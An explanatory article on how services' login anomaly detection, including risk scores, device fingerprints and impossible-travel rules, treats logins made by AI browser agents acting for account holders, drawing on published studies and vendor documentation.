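# Login anomaly detection when AI agents operate a person's accounts

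## How a service decides that a login is suspicious

Login anomaly detection compares each login to an online account with earlier ones to catch people using a stolen password. A service checks the login's location, device and browser, and sometimes how the person types. Until recently, account holders did nearly all of the legitimate logging in themselves. People now also let AI agents log in for them. These agents are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on websites for a person, here inside that person's own account. An agent may run in a data centre far from its user, in a browser that does not appear in the account's history, so its login can look much like a thief's.

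A delegated login is one that an agent makes, or that someone makes for it, with the account holder's consent, whereas an account takeover is the use of an account by someone the holder did not authorise. Network addresses and browser names don't show whether the holder consented, so a service has to infer it from indirect signs.

### Beyond the password

A correct password is weak evidence that the account's owner is logging in, because many passwords have leaked and people reuse them. Attackers automatically try the usernames and passwords from one site's breach on other sites' login pages. A second proof at every login would stop much of this, but few people opt in. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites adoption rates of 2.5% on Twitter and about 4% on Facebook in 2021. Risk-based authentication is a compromise in which the service scores each login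 by how far it departs from the account's history and asks for more proof only when the score is high.

When the password arrives, the server records the time of day and the network address, from which it derives the network's operator, the country and perhaps the city. It also records the browser's "user agent" string, which names the browser, its version and the operating system. Some services add screen size or language. Software then compares these values with the ones on file and computes a score. If the score is below a first threshold, the user gets in without noticing the check. Above that threshold, the service requires a step-up check, meaning extra proof such as a code sent to the user's phone. A service can block a login with a very high score outright, but services seldom do this because a misjudged account holder would have no way to correct the error.

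The thresholds depend on the losses a service expects from each response to a login. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) models every login as a choice between accepting, challenging and rejecting, and selects the action with the lowest expected loss. The loss from a challenge includes user friction, but a challenge also provides new evidence, which acceptance and rejection do not.

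Some evidence that a login is suspicious arrives only after the login has succeeded. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which scores sign-ins for organisations, runs some detections during the sign-in and others afterwards. Detections during the sign-in can trigger a demand for a second factor before the user gets in. Later detections take up to 48 hours to appear in an administrator's reports, and if the organisation's policy requires it, the user is then locked out until they reset their password. An agent's login can therefore succeed and still lead to a forced password reset two days later.

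### Local agents, cloud agents and data connections

How much of this checking an agent faces depends on where its browser runs. A local agent uses a browser on the user's computer, so it connects from the user's network address. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that clicks and types on sites where the user is already signed in, so there may be no new login to score. A cloud agent uses a browser on a remote computer run by the agent's provider. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the company's remote browser keeps its own cookies and sessions (a session is the period during which a service treats a browser as logged in). The user types the password and any security code into a form that passes them to the remote browser, and the login persists for later tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck dates this sign-in form to 25 August 2026.

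Google's Gemini Spark agent can use the local browser with the user's existing logins, but may move to a remote browser if the user's computer turns off, according to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. In the remote browser, it stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that some cloud agents reach websites through residential addresses instead of hosting addresses, which are network addresses that belong to data centres.

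An agent can also skip the website's login page and use an official data connection. With OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user signs in at the service that holds the data, reviews the permissions and authorises the access. Such connections usually use the OAuth 2.0 standard. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines it as a way for a third-party application to obtain limited access with the account holder's approval. The application never handles the password. It receives an access token, which an earlier IETF draft of the standard describes as a string that represents a particular scope and duration of access. The service can tell from the start that a third party is calling, and for whom. Telling agents from thieves is difficult mostly because so much of the web offers no such connection, and agents use the pages made for people.

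### The score

Wiefling and colleagues take their score from a model that Freeman and colleagues published in 2016. From the way the services behaved in earlier tests, they think that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn used this model and probably still did in 2022. For a user *u* and a login with *d* features, whose values are FV¹ to FVᵈ, the score is

S = p(FV¹) / p(FV¹ | u, legit) × … × p(FVᵈ) / p(FVᵈ | u, legit) × p(u | attack) / p(u | legit)

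Each feature of a login, such as the network or browser, contributes one fraction, which is the value's frequency among all logins to the service divided by its frequency in this user's own legitimate history. The numerator estimates how likely an attacker is to have that value, assuming that someone who knows nothing about the victim will have a network and browser drawn roughly from the general population. The fraction therefore compares how likely the value is for an attacker with how likely it is for this user. A match on something rare, such as a small local network, counts for more than a match on the world's most popular browser. Multiplying the fractions treats the features as independent of one another, which they are not quite.

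The last factor is the user's share of all attacks divided by the user's share of all logins. A service with no attack data can assume that all users are equally likely targets. The factor is then 1 for a user who logs in as often as average, and 0.1 for one who logs in ten times as often.

A value that the user has never shown before would make the denominator zero. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, avoid this by smoothing, which gives a small probability to values that are new to the user but plausible. The table below uses the same method. All its figures are invented, and the last factor is 1 throughout.

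| Login | Network | Browser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder, usual home network and usual browser | 5% ÷ 90% = 0.056 | 20% ÷ 95% = 0.21 | 0.012 |
| Account holder, usual home network, new browser | 5% ÷ 90% = 0.056 | 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4 | 0.22 |
| Cloud agent's first login, hosting network, new browser | 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10 | 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4 | 40 |
| Thief in the same cloud with the same browser | 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10 | 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4 | 40 |

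The agent's login scores about 3,400 times higher than the user's ordinary one. If the threshold were 1, the login from the new browser at home would pass, and the agent would face a step-up check. A local agent in the user's everyday browser would score 0.012, though it might not need to log in at all.

The thief's score of 40 is the harder problem, because no threshold can let the agent in and keep the thief out when their scores are equal. Information about attacks does not separate them either. Wiefling and colleagues describe an extended formula that multiplies each feature's fraction by how often the value turns up in attacks, which would raise the score of a login from a hosting network with a bad record. The agent and the thief come from the same network and are trying to log in to the same account, so both scores would rise by the same amount. To tell them apart, the service needs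 a feature on which they differ or a step-up check that only the account holder can answer.

### Detection and false alarms in Telenor's logins

Three rates describe how well such a system works. The detection rate is the share of takeover attempts that set off an alert. A false alarm is an alert on a login that the account holder made or authorised, and the false alarm rate is the share of such logins that set off a false alarm. An alert on a delegated login is therefore a false alarm, however odd the login looks. The base rate is the share of all logins that are takeovers.

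The best public evidence on the first two comes from login records that Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, gave to Wiefling and colleagues. The records are from the sign-on service that Telenor's customers use for billing and cloud storage. They cover 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts between February 2020 and February 2021, of which 12.5 million succeeded and 18.8 million failed. Telenor's security team had identified 87 of the successful logins as account takeovers.

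The researchers scored logins on network address and browser string, with the network's operator, the country, the operating system and the type of device as sub-features. They then tested the system against four types of attacker, all of whom already have the right password. A "naive" attacker connects from anywhere in the world. A "VPN" attacker uses an address in the victim's country and a popular browser. A "targeted" attacker also imitates the victim's likely location, device and browser. For the "very targeted" attacker, they replayed the 87 real takeovers. For each attacker, they set the threshold to stop a chosen share of the attacks, replayed all the legitimate logins in order, and counted how often the system would have required more proof from a legitimate user.

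The table gives their result for the median user with twelve past logins, as the number of logins per request for more proof.

| Share of attacks stopped | Naive attacker | VPN attacker | Targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.71 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | never | 12 | 12 |

Risk-based authentication seems to ask for more proof more often than Wiefling and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They conclude that it rarely does so, even when it blocks more than 99% of targeted attacks, but at 99.5% the median user has to prove their identity at five logins out of twelve. Most Telenor customers had far fewer than twelve logins on file, with an average of 3.8. With a history of four, stopping at least 99% of the VPN or targeted attackers meant a check at every second login. Real takeovers were harder to stop.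 The system caught 78% of them with a check at every sixth login, but to reach 83% it had to check the median user at seven logins out of twelve.

However, most attackers did not try very hard. About 97% of the attacks the researchers identified (2.2 million incidents) came from outside the victim's country, and a fairly relaxed threshold stops nearly all of those. Similarly, a 2019 study by Doerfler and colleagues, cited by Wiefling and colleagues, found that Google's system blocked 99.99% of automated takeover attempts and 92% of phishing attacks.

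The less often people logged in, the more likely each login was to trigger a check. With the system set to stop 99% of VPN and targeted attackers, daily users were checked at every fourth login, while people who logged in once a week or less were checked almost every time. Over a longer gap, the browser is more likely to update or the network address to change, so the next login matches the record less closely. Occasional logins by a cloud agent would presumably be checked at least as often, but the data come from 2020 and 2021, before people had such agents, and cannot show this directly.

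The study also tested several refinements. Adding each user's record of failed logins to the score improved detection of the replayed takeovers but worsened it for the other attackers. Adding the attack record of each network and browser worsened results against all attackers, because many had chosen popular values, which made honest users with the same browser look suspicious too. A threshold that varies with the length of the user's history worked better. It stopped over 99.5% of targeted attacks while checking the median user at no more than every second login. The researchers also tested a feature from their 2021 paper, the round-trip time, which is how long the user's device takes to answer a signal from the server. It separated attackers from users nearly as well as the network address did, and it is hard to fake because only a device near the server can answer quickly. For a cloud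 agent, it would presumably reflect the data centre's location rather than the user's.

The 2021 paper covers a much smaller service, a learning site for medical students with 780 users and 9,555 logins, most of them from one city. There the same score stopped 99.5% of targeted attackers with a check every sixth login, a better result than at Telenor. The paper also tests a cruder method, which only checks whether each value has appeared in the user's history. A tiny change in that method's threshold cut its detection rate from 98% to 75%.

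None of these figures include the base rate of account theft, which changes how an alert should be interpreted. Eighty-seven takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins is about 7 in a million. If attackers' networks and browsers resemble everyone else's, as the basic formula assumes, then multiplying the base rate by the score gives the odds that a particular login is a theft. The invented score of 40 means that a login looks 40 times more like an attacker than like the user, but the odds of theft are still only about 1 in 3,600, so the login is almost certainly legitimate. The true odds are probably higher, because Telenor's team will have missed some takeovers and attackers do favour certain networks. But even if these two effects together made theft 30 times more likely, more than 99 in 100 alerts at this score would be false alarms.

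The alerts can still be reasonable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a takeover does €500 of damage and that a user values the inconvenience of typing in a code at ten cents. A check that reliably stops the thief is then worthwhile whenever the chance of theft exceeds 1 in 5,000, as it does at a score of 40. Services therefore have good reason to accept many false alarms as long as each one causes little inconvenience. Entering a code from a phone is easy for someone sitting at the keyboard, but the same check is more disruptive when an agent is working unattended, because the task has to wait until its user looks at the phone.

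### Tests of large services from outside

Commercial services do not publish their scores or thresholds, but researchers can create accounts, use them normally for a few weeks, then change one thing at a time and observe how the service responds. Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2019), in *Is This Really You?*, tested eight services this way with 28 invented identities and 224 accounts, in tests dating back to the winter of 2017–18. The games shop GOG.com asked for an emailed code at every new network address. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn asked for more proof when the address was in another country. Facebook asked for it only on a couple of very active accounts, and Steam, Twitch and iCloud did not ask for it in any test.

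One of the new addresses belonged to Amazon's cloud in Frankfurt, in the same country as the accounts' usual address. GOG.com reacted as it did to any change, Google sent a security alert by email, and the other six did nothing. A hosting address by itself therefore does not seem to have counted for much at that time. Combinations of changes counted for more. LinkedIn asked for extra proof when the Frankfurt address came with any one other change, such as a new browser. A cloud agent's first login would have had both. For the same two changes, Google only sent an email, but it required a step-up check when the login time and time zone were also unusual.

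Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, retested Google, Amazon and Facebook in November and December 2022. Device changes, which included a different browser string, language or screen size, rarely triggered a response. This fits the calculation above, in which a new browser on the home network scores only 0.22. Location changes mattered more, but inconsistently. In most tests, Google challenged only the accounts that had required a phone number at setup and let through those created on an Android phone. When Amazon reacted, it asked for the password again and added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Neither is much of an obstacle to a thief who has the password. The study used fourteen new accounts under invented names, some of which Facebook blocked partway through, so it is thin evidence of how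 the services treat established customers. The companies have also had four years since then to change their systems.

Facebook never showed a step-up check in these tests. It either accepted the login or refused it with a message that the credentials were wrong. An account holder who had typed the right password into a cloud agent's sign-in form would not learn the real cause from that message.

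Many sites only notify the user after a login. *Simple But Not Secure* (2024), a security analysis of two-factor login systems, found 45 websites that send an email about a new or unusual login. At 24 of them the email only reported a new device, and at only two was it classed as suspicious-login verification. Someone who sends a cloud agent to a site that only notifies users can expect a warning about a login they requested, and the agent will already be in the account when they read it.

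## Device fingerprints and network addresses

A device fingerprint is the set of browser, system and connection traits by which a service recognises a machine. It can help the service judge whether the account has used the machine before and whether a program is operating it. One answer does not determine the other, because an agent may run in the account holder's everyday browser and a person may log in by hand on a new phone.

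| | A person operates the machine | A program operates the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The account has used it before | Account holder on their own laptop | Local agent in the holder's browser, or malware on the holder's laptop |
| The account has never used it | Account holder on a new phone, or a thief typing in a stolen password | Cloud agent's first login, or a program trying out leaked passwords |

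Three of the four cells contain both a legitimate user and an intruder, so neither answer shows whether the account holder consented. Services also use the answers in separate checks, and a cloud agent can fail either one. A risk score compares the machine with the account's history, whereas the bot filters that many sites run in front of their pages look for automation and may have no data on the account.

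### From the network address to the cookie

The server receives the network address first. Commercial databases list who operates each address and whether it belongs to a home provider, a mobile provider or a data centre, and some also record past abuse. A familiar network is only modest evidence of a familiar machine, because the account holder shares it with neighbours. A data-centre address is better evidence of automation, since few people browse from a data centre, although some company networks and privacy services route their users through one.

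The browser then sets up an encrypted connection through a handshake under TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard that protects most web traffic. It starts with an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods, protocol versions and optional extensions it supports. This list depends on the software and hardly at all on the person using it. A widely used tool called JA4 condenses the message into a short code. For example, a code that begins "t13d2812h2" stands for a TCP connection with TLS 1.3, 28 encryption methods and 12 extensions. The rest of the code is a hash of the details.

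Everyone with the same version of Chrome sends much the same handshake, so it is poor evidence that an account has used a particular machine. The handshake can also vary on one machine. Fayolle and colleagues recorded three different codes from a single version of Chrome, depending on the transport protocol and whether the browser was resuming an earlier connection. The handshakes from two versions of Firefox differed by one extension, so a routine update can change the code too. The handshake is more useful for detecting automation, because a program that is not an ordinary browser often sends a different one.

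Once the page loads, a script can read the browser's traits, such as screen size, fonts, language, number of processor cores and which permissions the browser supports. Although many people share any one of these values, few share the whole combination, so it often identifies a home computer without anything being stored on it. The same script can look for signs of automation, including a flag that common browser automation tools set by default.

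Unlike a screen size, a cookie is something the service creates and can make unique to one browser on one account. The service writes a random value into the browser at one login, and the browser returns it on later visits. If the right cookie comes back, the login almost certainly comes from the same browser or from someone who copied the cookie. A missing cookie is much weaker evidence that someone else is logging in, because people clear their cookies and buy new computers.

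### Six agents on ten test sites

Fayolle and colleagues measured what agents look like at each of these layers. They built ten honeypot sites, which exist only to record their visitors. Each site showed a clock and a form that asked for a first name, a last name and a short text. One site had no protection, and the other nine each had one or more common bot defences, from a text file with a request that bots stay away to CAPTCHAs and filters by Cloudflare, a company that hosts and protects websites. A visit succeeded only if the visitor submitted the form with the session's cookie and the newly generated code shown on the page, which ruled out agents working from a saved copy.

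Between 28 January and 24 February 2026 the researchers started 1,449 visits, of which 1,383 were usable. Cloudflare stopped 61 of the other 66 before they reached the sites. The researchers made 40 of the visits by hand, and the rest came from six AI agents, three simple programs that download pages and three browser automation frameworks. Everything local ran on two Linux laptops.

The table leaves out Crawl4AI, one of the six agents, which collects page content and does not work inside accounts. Claude for Chrome is Anthropic's browser extension. OpenClaw is an open-source program that controlled the user's own Chrome in this test. Browser Use can run on the user's computer or on its developer's computers.

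| Visitor | Networks | Addresses labelled as hosting | Handshake | Processor cores reported | Cookies between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 0% | Ordinary Chrome or Firefox | 8 | Kept |
| Claude for Chrome (local) | 1 | 0% | Same as ordinary Chrome | 8 | Shared with the user |
| OpenClaw (local) | 1 | 0% | Same as ordinary Chrome | 8 | Kept |
| Browser Use (local) | 1 | 0% | Same as ordinary Chrome | 8 | New each time |
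| Browser Use (cloud) | 35 | 2% | Its own | 2 to 64 | New each time |
| ChatGPT Agent (cloud) | 1 | 88% | Its own | 13 | Kept |
| Skyvern (cloud) | 34 | 1% | One shared with Chrome, one its own | 32 | Partly kept |

The local agents used the researchers' own IP address, so the address didn't reveal that a program was at work. ChatGPT Agent was easier to spot because all its visits came from Cloudflare's network in the European Union. The reputation service IPLocate labelled 88% of its addresses as hosting and 14% as sources of abuse. A website that recognised Cloudflare's network would have detected every visit, including those from the 12% of addresses that IPLocate didn't label as hosting. The researchers work in France, so the test can't show whether an American customer's agent would also appear in Europe, which would matter for rules that flag impossibly fast travel between logins.

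The cloud version of Browser Use and Skyvern each connected from about 35 networks, almost none of them labelled as hosting. Both companies advertise residential addresses. These make an agent look less automated but no more familiar, and possibly less so. If an agent's logins were spread evenly over 35 networks, its second login would have a 1 in 35 chance of coming from a network already on file. After twelve logins, the chance for the next one would still be only about 29%, whereas an agent that always uses one network matches from the second login onwards. Real logins will not be spread so evenly, but a service that demands a code at every new address, as GOG.com did in the 2019 tests, would interrupt such an agent repeatedly.

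The handshakes distinguished only the cloud agents from people. All 65 ChatGPT Agent visits had the same JA4 code, and no other tool in the test shared it. The agent offered more encryption methods and fewer extensions than most other tools, probably to stay compatible with older websites. The cloud version of Browser Use had the same code in 98% of its visits. The local agents mostly had the same codes as a person using Chrome, since most of them were controlling an ordinary copy of Chrome.

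The browser traits were the most informative layer. To find out which traits marked which tool, the researchers gave each value *v* a score for each tool *t*:

V = P(v | t) × (1 − P(v | other tools))

A fingerprint value scores 1 for a tool when that tool always has it and no other tool ever does. ChatGPT Agent's screen size of 1280 × 960 scored 1, and so did its 13 processor cores, an unusual number for a home computer. Skyvern was the only tool to use Microsoft's Edge browser. Concealment features often made agents easier to detect because they introduced combinations of traits that real browsers rarely have.

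The researchers then trained a classifier to name the tool behind each visit, using 80% of the visits for training and the rest for testing. It was right 60% of the time from the network address alone, 45% from the handshake, 81% from those two together and 93% from the browser traits. With all three it was right 99.3% of the time. (A separate study, *FP-Agent*, got stronger signals from an agent's behaviour than from its browser traits alone.)

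However, a website that could identify an agent did not necessarily block it. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw each got through all nine defended sites with at least one of the models the researchers tried. ChatGPT Agent failed only where a site used Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs, which left it waiting on a verification page. Cloudflare's free bot filter let through even simple download programs that openly gave their names. The researchers found that the filter acted only on traffic from known data centres, and their own traffic came from university addresses. In another 20 attempts, Claude for Chrome refused to solve one of the CAPTCHAs, citing its safety rules, so the user would have to solve it during a real login.

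### How far the 99.3% carries over to real logins

The 99.3% figure is probably too optimistic for a working login page, because the classifier was trained and tested on visits by the same tools on the same machines. A service would have to recognise agents on computers it has never seen, among millions of people whose computers also vary. The human visits came from only two laptops, so some of the differences between people and local agents may be accidents of the set-up. For example, the most distinctive screen size was 2560 × 1440 for the human visits and 1920 × 1080 for the three local agents in the table, which could be the effect of an external monitor. About half of the human visits used Firefox, while the local agents all used Chrome or its open-source relative Chromium.

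If one login in a thousand comes from an agent, the classifier will wrongly flag about seven people for every agent it finds, even if its real rate of mistaking people for agents is only 0.7%. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads to closer inspection, but it would be a poor reason to lock an account.

The results for cloud agents look more reliable because they rest on traits of the provider's machines rather than the researchers' laptops. They may still become outdated, since Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within their four-month study. A service would therefore have to keep its agent fingerprints up to date.

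More importantly for account security, no agent in the test logged in to a real account. The sites gave each visitor a session cookie, but there were no passwords, login histories or account owners to alert. The study is therefore good evidence about detecting automation, but only indirect evidence about whether an agent's machine would look unfamiliar to a bank or shop.

### Signing in through ChatGPT Work

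Reports on ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks, offer some evidence from real accounts. When its cloud browser launched in July 2026, it could open only public pages. According to OpenAI's instructions at the time, a task stopped if a website required a login. On 25 August, OpenAI added the sign-in form described in the previous section.

Before the login form appears, a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the website's address and a preview of the form before typing anything. The agent's model does not see the username or password. If the form doesn't work, the user can take control of the remote browser from a phone or computer. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie left in the remote browser gives access to the account without the password or second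 factor.

The account holder does all the typing in this procedure, but the login reaches the website from the remote browser, which has the address, handshake and traits of a cloud machine. A filter that looks for automation could therefore reject a human's login.

OpenAI's current help page warns that a site may block the cloud browser even if the site works in the user's own browser, but it doesn't mention new-device alerts. Buzz Manchester, a weaker source, is the clearest on that point. It reports that sign-ins appear to websites as coming from a new device, and that some sites let the user mark ChatGPT as trusted for later visits. The article should be read with some caution, because it also repeats the July ban on logins as if it still applied. But its claim about new devices follows from how the browser works. The cloud browser can't read the cookies on the user's devices, so on its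 first visit to a site it can't return any that the site has set for the account holder.

Few trials have been published, and their results are mixed. John Voorhees tested ChatGPT Work's cloud browser the day after its release for MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. Some websites' security measures blocked the login. On others, ChatGPT asked Voorhees to take over, but the screen froze or no login panel appeared. Login succeeded on a site with a simple username and password, and on Apple's dashboard for affiliate links after several CAPTCHAs. Voorhees signed in to both from an iPhone and could then use them from a Mac as well, because the same remote browser was still visiting the websites.

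Meinecke's *What Is the ChatGPT Browser and How Does It Work?* describes a successful login to a phone provider, after which the agent downloaded an invoice. In a new chat, the agent fetched another invoice without a second login. Amazon, however, rejected the browser as an unsupported client for a business account. In the test Buzz Manchester describes, eBay asked for a verification code, and the agent relayed the request without making clear where to find the code. Airbnb required the user to sign in by hand through the live view of the remote browser. Once signed in, the agent did its tasks on both sites.

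Most of these obstacles look like checks for automation. A CAPTCHA is meant to stop programs, and "unsupported client" refers to the browser, apparently not to the account's history. The code from eBay could be a step-up check on an unfamiliar device, or the account may always require a second factor. None of the testers reports logging in to the same account from an ordinary browser on a new computer, which would have helped to show whether the sites were reacting to automation or to an unfamiliar device. The trials also cover only a handful of sites, mostly in the feature's first days, so they can't show how often logins fail now.

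Persistent sessions should reduce the number of checks, but the user has to log in again when a session expires or after clearing a site's data from the cloud browser. Clearing the data is worse because it probably also removes any cookie the site used to recognise the browser.

OpenAI's desktop app offers a local alternative, a built-in browser that runs on the user's computer, where the user signs in to websites. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may suggest Chrome instead if the Chrome extension can use a session that is already open. In the previous section's invented example, the built-in browser would score close to the 0.22 of a new browser on the home network, far below the 40 of a cloud agent's first login.

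### One fingerprint, many customers

Home computers differ because people buy different models, install different fonts and update them at different times. Providers of cloud agents have good reason to use identical machines, which are cheaper to run and easier to fix. The fingerprint of such a machine identifies the provider very well but is of little use for telling its customers apart.

The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent, whose 65 visits on three separate days all had the same handshake, screen size and number of processor cores. Fayolle and colleagues did not compare different customers' agents, but another subscriber's browser would probably look the same because users can't change the product's settings. Browser Use varied more, with 2 to 64 cores, but this variation doesn't identify customers either if each task may run on a different machine.

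OpenAI's newer product gives site operators the same provider-wide label. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that security companies such as Akamai and HUMAN list the cloud browser under the existing name ChatGPT Agent, and that its requests are signed to show that they come from ChatGPT. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. The label and signature therefore don't identify the user who sent the browser. OpenAI's guidance on some of its other products makes the same point about network addresses, which identify a network that OpenAI operates, "not a specific user or workspace".

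A trait can identify a tool perfectly but be useless for telling its customers apart. When *t* in the V score above stands for a tool, the screen size of 1280 × 960 scores 1, because every ChatGPT Agent visit had it and no other tool's visits did. When *t* stands for one customer among all those who use that agent, the score falls to 0, because every customer's agent has the same screen size.

This matters most after the account holder has approved a few of the agent's logins. The service adds those logins to the account's history and then treats the provider's network and browser as normal for that account. The next table continues the invented example from the previous section and assumes that the agent has made half of the recorded logins.

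| Login | Network | Browser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's first login | 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10 | 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4 | 40 |
| Agent's login, once it makes up half the history | 1% ÷ 50% = 0.02 | 2% ÷ 50% = 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| Thief with the same provider's agent, at that point | 1% ÷ 50% = 0.02 | 2% ÷ 50% = 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| Account holder at home, at that point | 5% ÷ 45% = 0.11 | 20% ÷ 47.5% = 0.42 | 0.047 |

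By this formula, a thief who uses the same provider looks more normal than the account holder at home. Most of that gap is an artefact, because the formula multiplies network and browser as if they were independent, but here they always occur together. If the service treated each pair of network and browser as a single trait, the thief and the account holder would both score about 0.02. That is still a bad result, because the thief only has to resemble a popular product, whereas a thief with an ordinary home computer would have to resemble one particular person.

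Shared fingerprints can also cause false alarms. Services have reason to be suspicious when one machine logs in to many accounts, because programs that test leaked passwords do this. Thousands of customers with near-identical cloud browsers would look much like one such machine. If a few thieves used the same provider, penalising the fingerprint would also affect its honest customers, as happened with popular browsers in the Telenor data.

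A service can avoid much of this by not letting the provider's traits raise or lower the score, and relying on the cookie to tell customers apart. The first login from a cloud browser would then lead to a step-up check, after which the service would set a cookie to recognize that one browser. This should work for an agent that keeps its cookies, as ChatGPT Agent did in the test. By default, Browser Use started each visit without cookies, so customers who kept that setting would face the check at every login.

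## Impossible-travel alerts

An impossible-travel check compares two logins to the same account. It looks up roughly where each network address is, divides the distance between them by the time between the logins, and raises an alert if the result is faster than anyone could travel. The simplest versions need no record of the user's habits and ignore cookies and device fingerprints, so a cloud agent can set off an alert even on a site that already recognises its browser.

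The best-documented impossible-travel alerts come from companies that sell security software to organisations, so they mostly concern work accounts. The alert usually goes to a security team after the login has succeeded, and the team may then lock the account.

### Elastic's rule for Microsoft Entra ID

Elastic, whose software collects and searches organisations' logs, publishes the full code of its detection rules. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* (2026) covers sign-ins to Entra ID, the login service that many employers use for Microsoft 365 and other software. The rule works as follows:

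1. Every 30 minutes, it collects the successful interactive sign-ins of the past 90 minutes. In an interactive sign-in, someone supplies a password or other proof, whereas in a non-interactive one, software renews existing access in the background.
2. It groups each user's sign-ins by country and region (a US state, for example) and averages the coordinates in each region to get a single point.
3. It keeps only the users who appear in two to five regions. A travelling employee's phone can seem to pass through three or four in 90 minutes, and the distance estimate in the next step gets worse as regions are added.
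4. It draws a rectangle of latitude and longitude around the points and measures the diagonal. With two regions, this is simply the distance between them. With three or more, the corners may be places where nobody signed in, so the diagonal can be longer than any real journey.
5. It takes the time from the user's first sign-in to the first sign-in in the last new region, and divides the distance by it.
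6. It raises an alert if the distance is at least 500 km and the speed at least 800 km/h.

At 800 km/h, a traveller covers 1,200 km in 90 minutes. If two sign-ins more than 1,200 km apart are included in the same run of the query, the speed between them will always be too high, unless they occur less than a minute apart, in which case the rule calculates no speed. At exactly 500 km, the second sign-in has to come within 37.5 minutes of the first to look too fast. The query runs every half hour, so even if the logs arrive promptly, two sign-ins are certain to be included in the same run only if they occur at most an hour apart.

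Many people sign in to a work account in the morning and stay signed in. If an agent signs in that afternoon, the rule has no user sign-in within its 90-minute window to compare with the agent's.

### Datadog's and Microsoft's versions

Datadog, another monitoring company, uses thresholds of 500 km and 1,000 km/h. Its customers choose which log entries to compare, including entries that aren't logins. For example, Datadog's rule *Impossible travel event observed from 1Password user* compares each log entry from a password manager with the previous one. Customers can also turn on a learning mode that records each user's usual cities over 24 hours and removes a city after 30 days without a visit. In this mode, a journey that the user has apparently made before doesn't cause another alert.

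Microsoft has two separate detections. "Atypical travel", part of Entra ID Protection, looks for two sign-ins from distant places, at least one of which may also be unusual for that user. It learns a new user's behaviour for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first, and ignores VPNs (services that route a user's traffic through another location) and places that colleagues regularly use. "Impossible travel", part of Defender for Cloud Apps, compares whole countries and gives no alert for two actions in the same country or bordering countries, according to Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies*.

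| | What it compares | Threshold | Learning period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Successful interactive sign-ins within 90 minutes | 500 km and 800 km/h | None | Non-interactive sign-ins |
| Datadog | Log entries the customer selects | 500 km and 1,000 km/h | None, or 24 hours | In learning mode, usual cities and repeated journeys |
| Microsoft, atypical travel | Sign-ins | Not published | 14 days or 10 logins | VPNs, places colleagues regularly use |
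| Microsoft, impossible travel | Activities, including those within one session | Faster than the user could travel between two countries | 7 days | VPNs, cloud providers, places colleagues regularly use, failed and non-interactive logins |

Detectors that learn usual locations should raise fewer alerts about agents that always connect from the same place. Datadog's learning mode would raise an alert the first time a user appeared to travel from London to an agent's data centre, but not the second time. Microsoft's atypical travel detection might raise alerts for the first few employees who use a cloud agent, but would then count the agent's location as one that colleagues use. Microsoft doesn't publish how many colleagues that takes.

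Agents that change IP address, such as Skyvern and the cloud version of Browser Use, benefit less. Fayolle and colleagues attribute the many networks these agents use to residential IP addresses in the United States. If those addresses are in many different cities, a system that stores known cities would keep encountering new ones, and the agent's own logins could look like impossible travel between American cities.

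Microsoft's impossible-travel detection also considers more than distance and time. *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (assafyatziv, 2022), a post on the company's security blog, explains that the system groups a user's activity in each country into a "visit" and records the browsers and internet providers used. It raises no alert if the two visits are similar enough, or if both look normal for that user. Evidence that the user passed a second-factor check or was on a registered device also makes a visit less suspicious. A cloud agent will usually use a different browser from the user's and is unlikely to run on a registered device, but the user may well have completed the second factor while signing it in.

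### Four delegated logins

Suppose a user in London signs in to a work account at 9:00, then signs in again at 9:10 through a cloud agent whose browser runs in a data centre in Virginia. The two locations are about 5,900 km apart, so the implied speed is 35,400 km/h, about 44 times Elastic's threshold, and the rule raises an alert. A step-up check doesn't prevent the alert, because the rule counts only successful sign-ins and the agent's login succeeds when the user enters the right code.

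If the agent signs in at 11:00 instead, Elastic's rule raises no alert, although nobody can get from London to Virginia in two hours. Under Datadog's thresholds, the agent's login would count as impossible travel for 5.9 hours after the user's. For a user who signs in once at 9:00 and has the agent sign in at a random time between then and 17:00, the chance of an alert would be at most 19% under Elastic's rule and about 74% under Datadog's without learning. Logins on real working days are less regular, but the gap is large enough that the choice of product probably matters more than the choice of agent.

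A local agent normally connects from the user's own address, so there is no distance to measure. But if the user is away from the computer and signs in on a phone in New York while the agent signs in from a laptop at home in London, the two logins would produce the same kind of alert as the cloud agent, except that the user's login would be the distant one.

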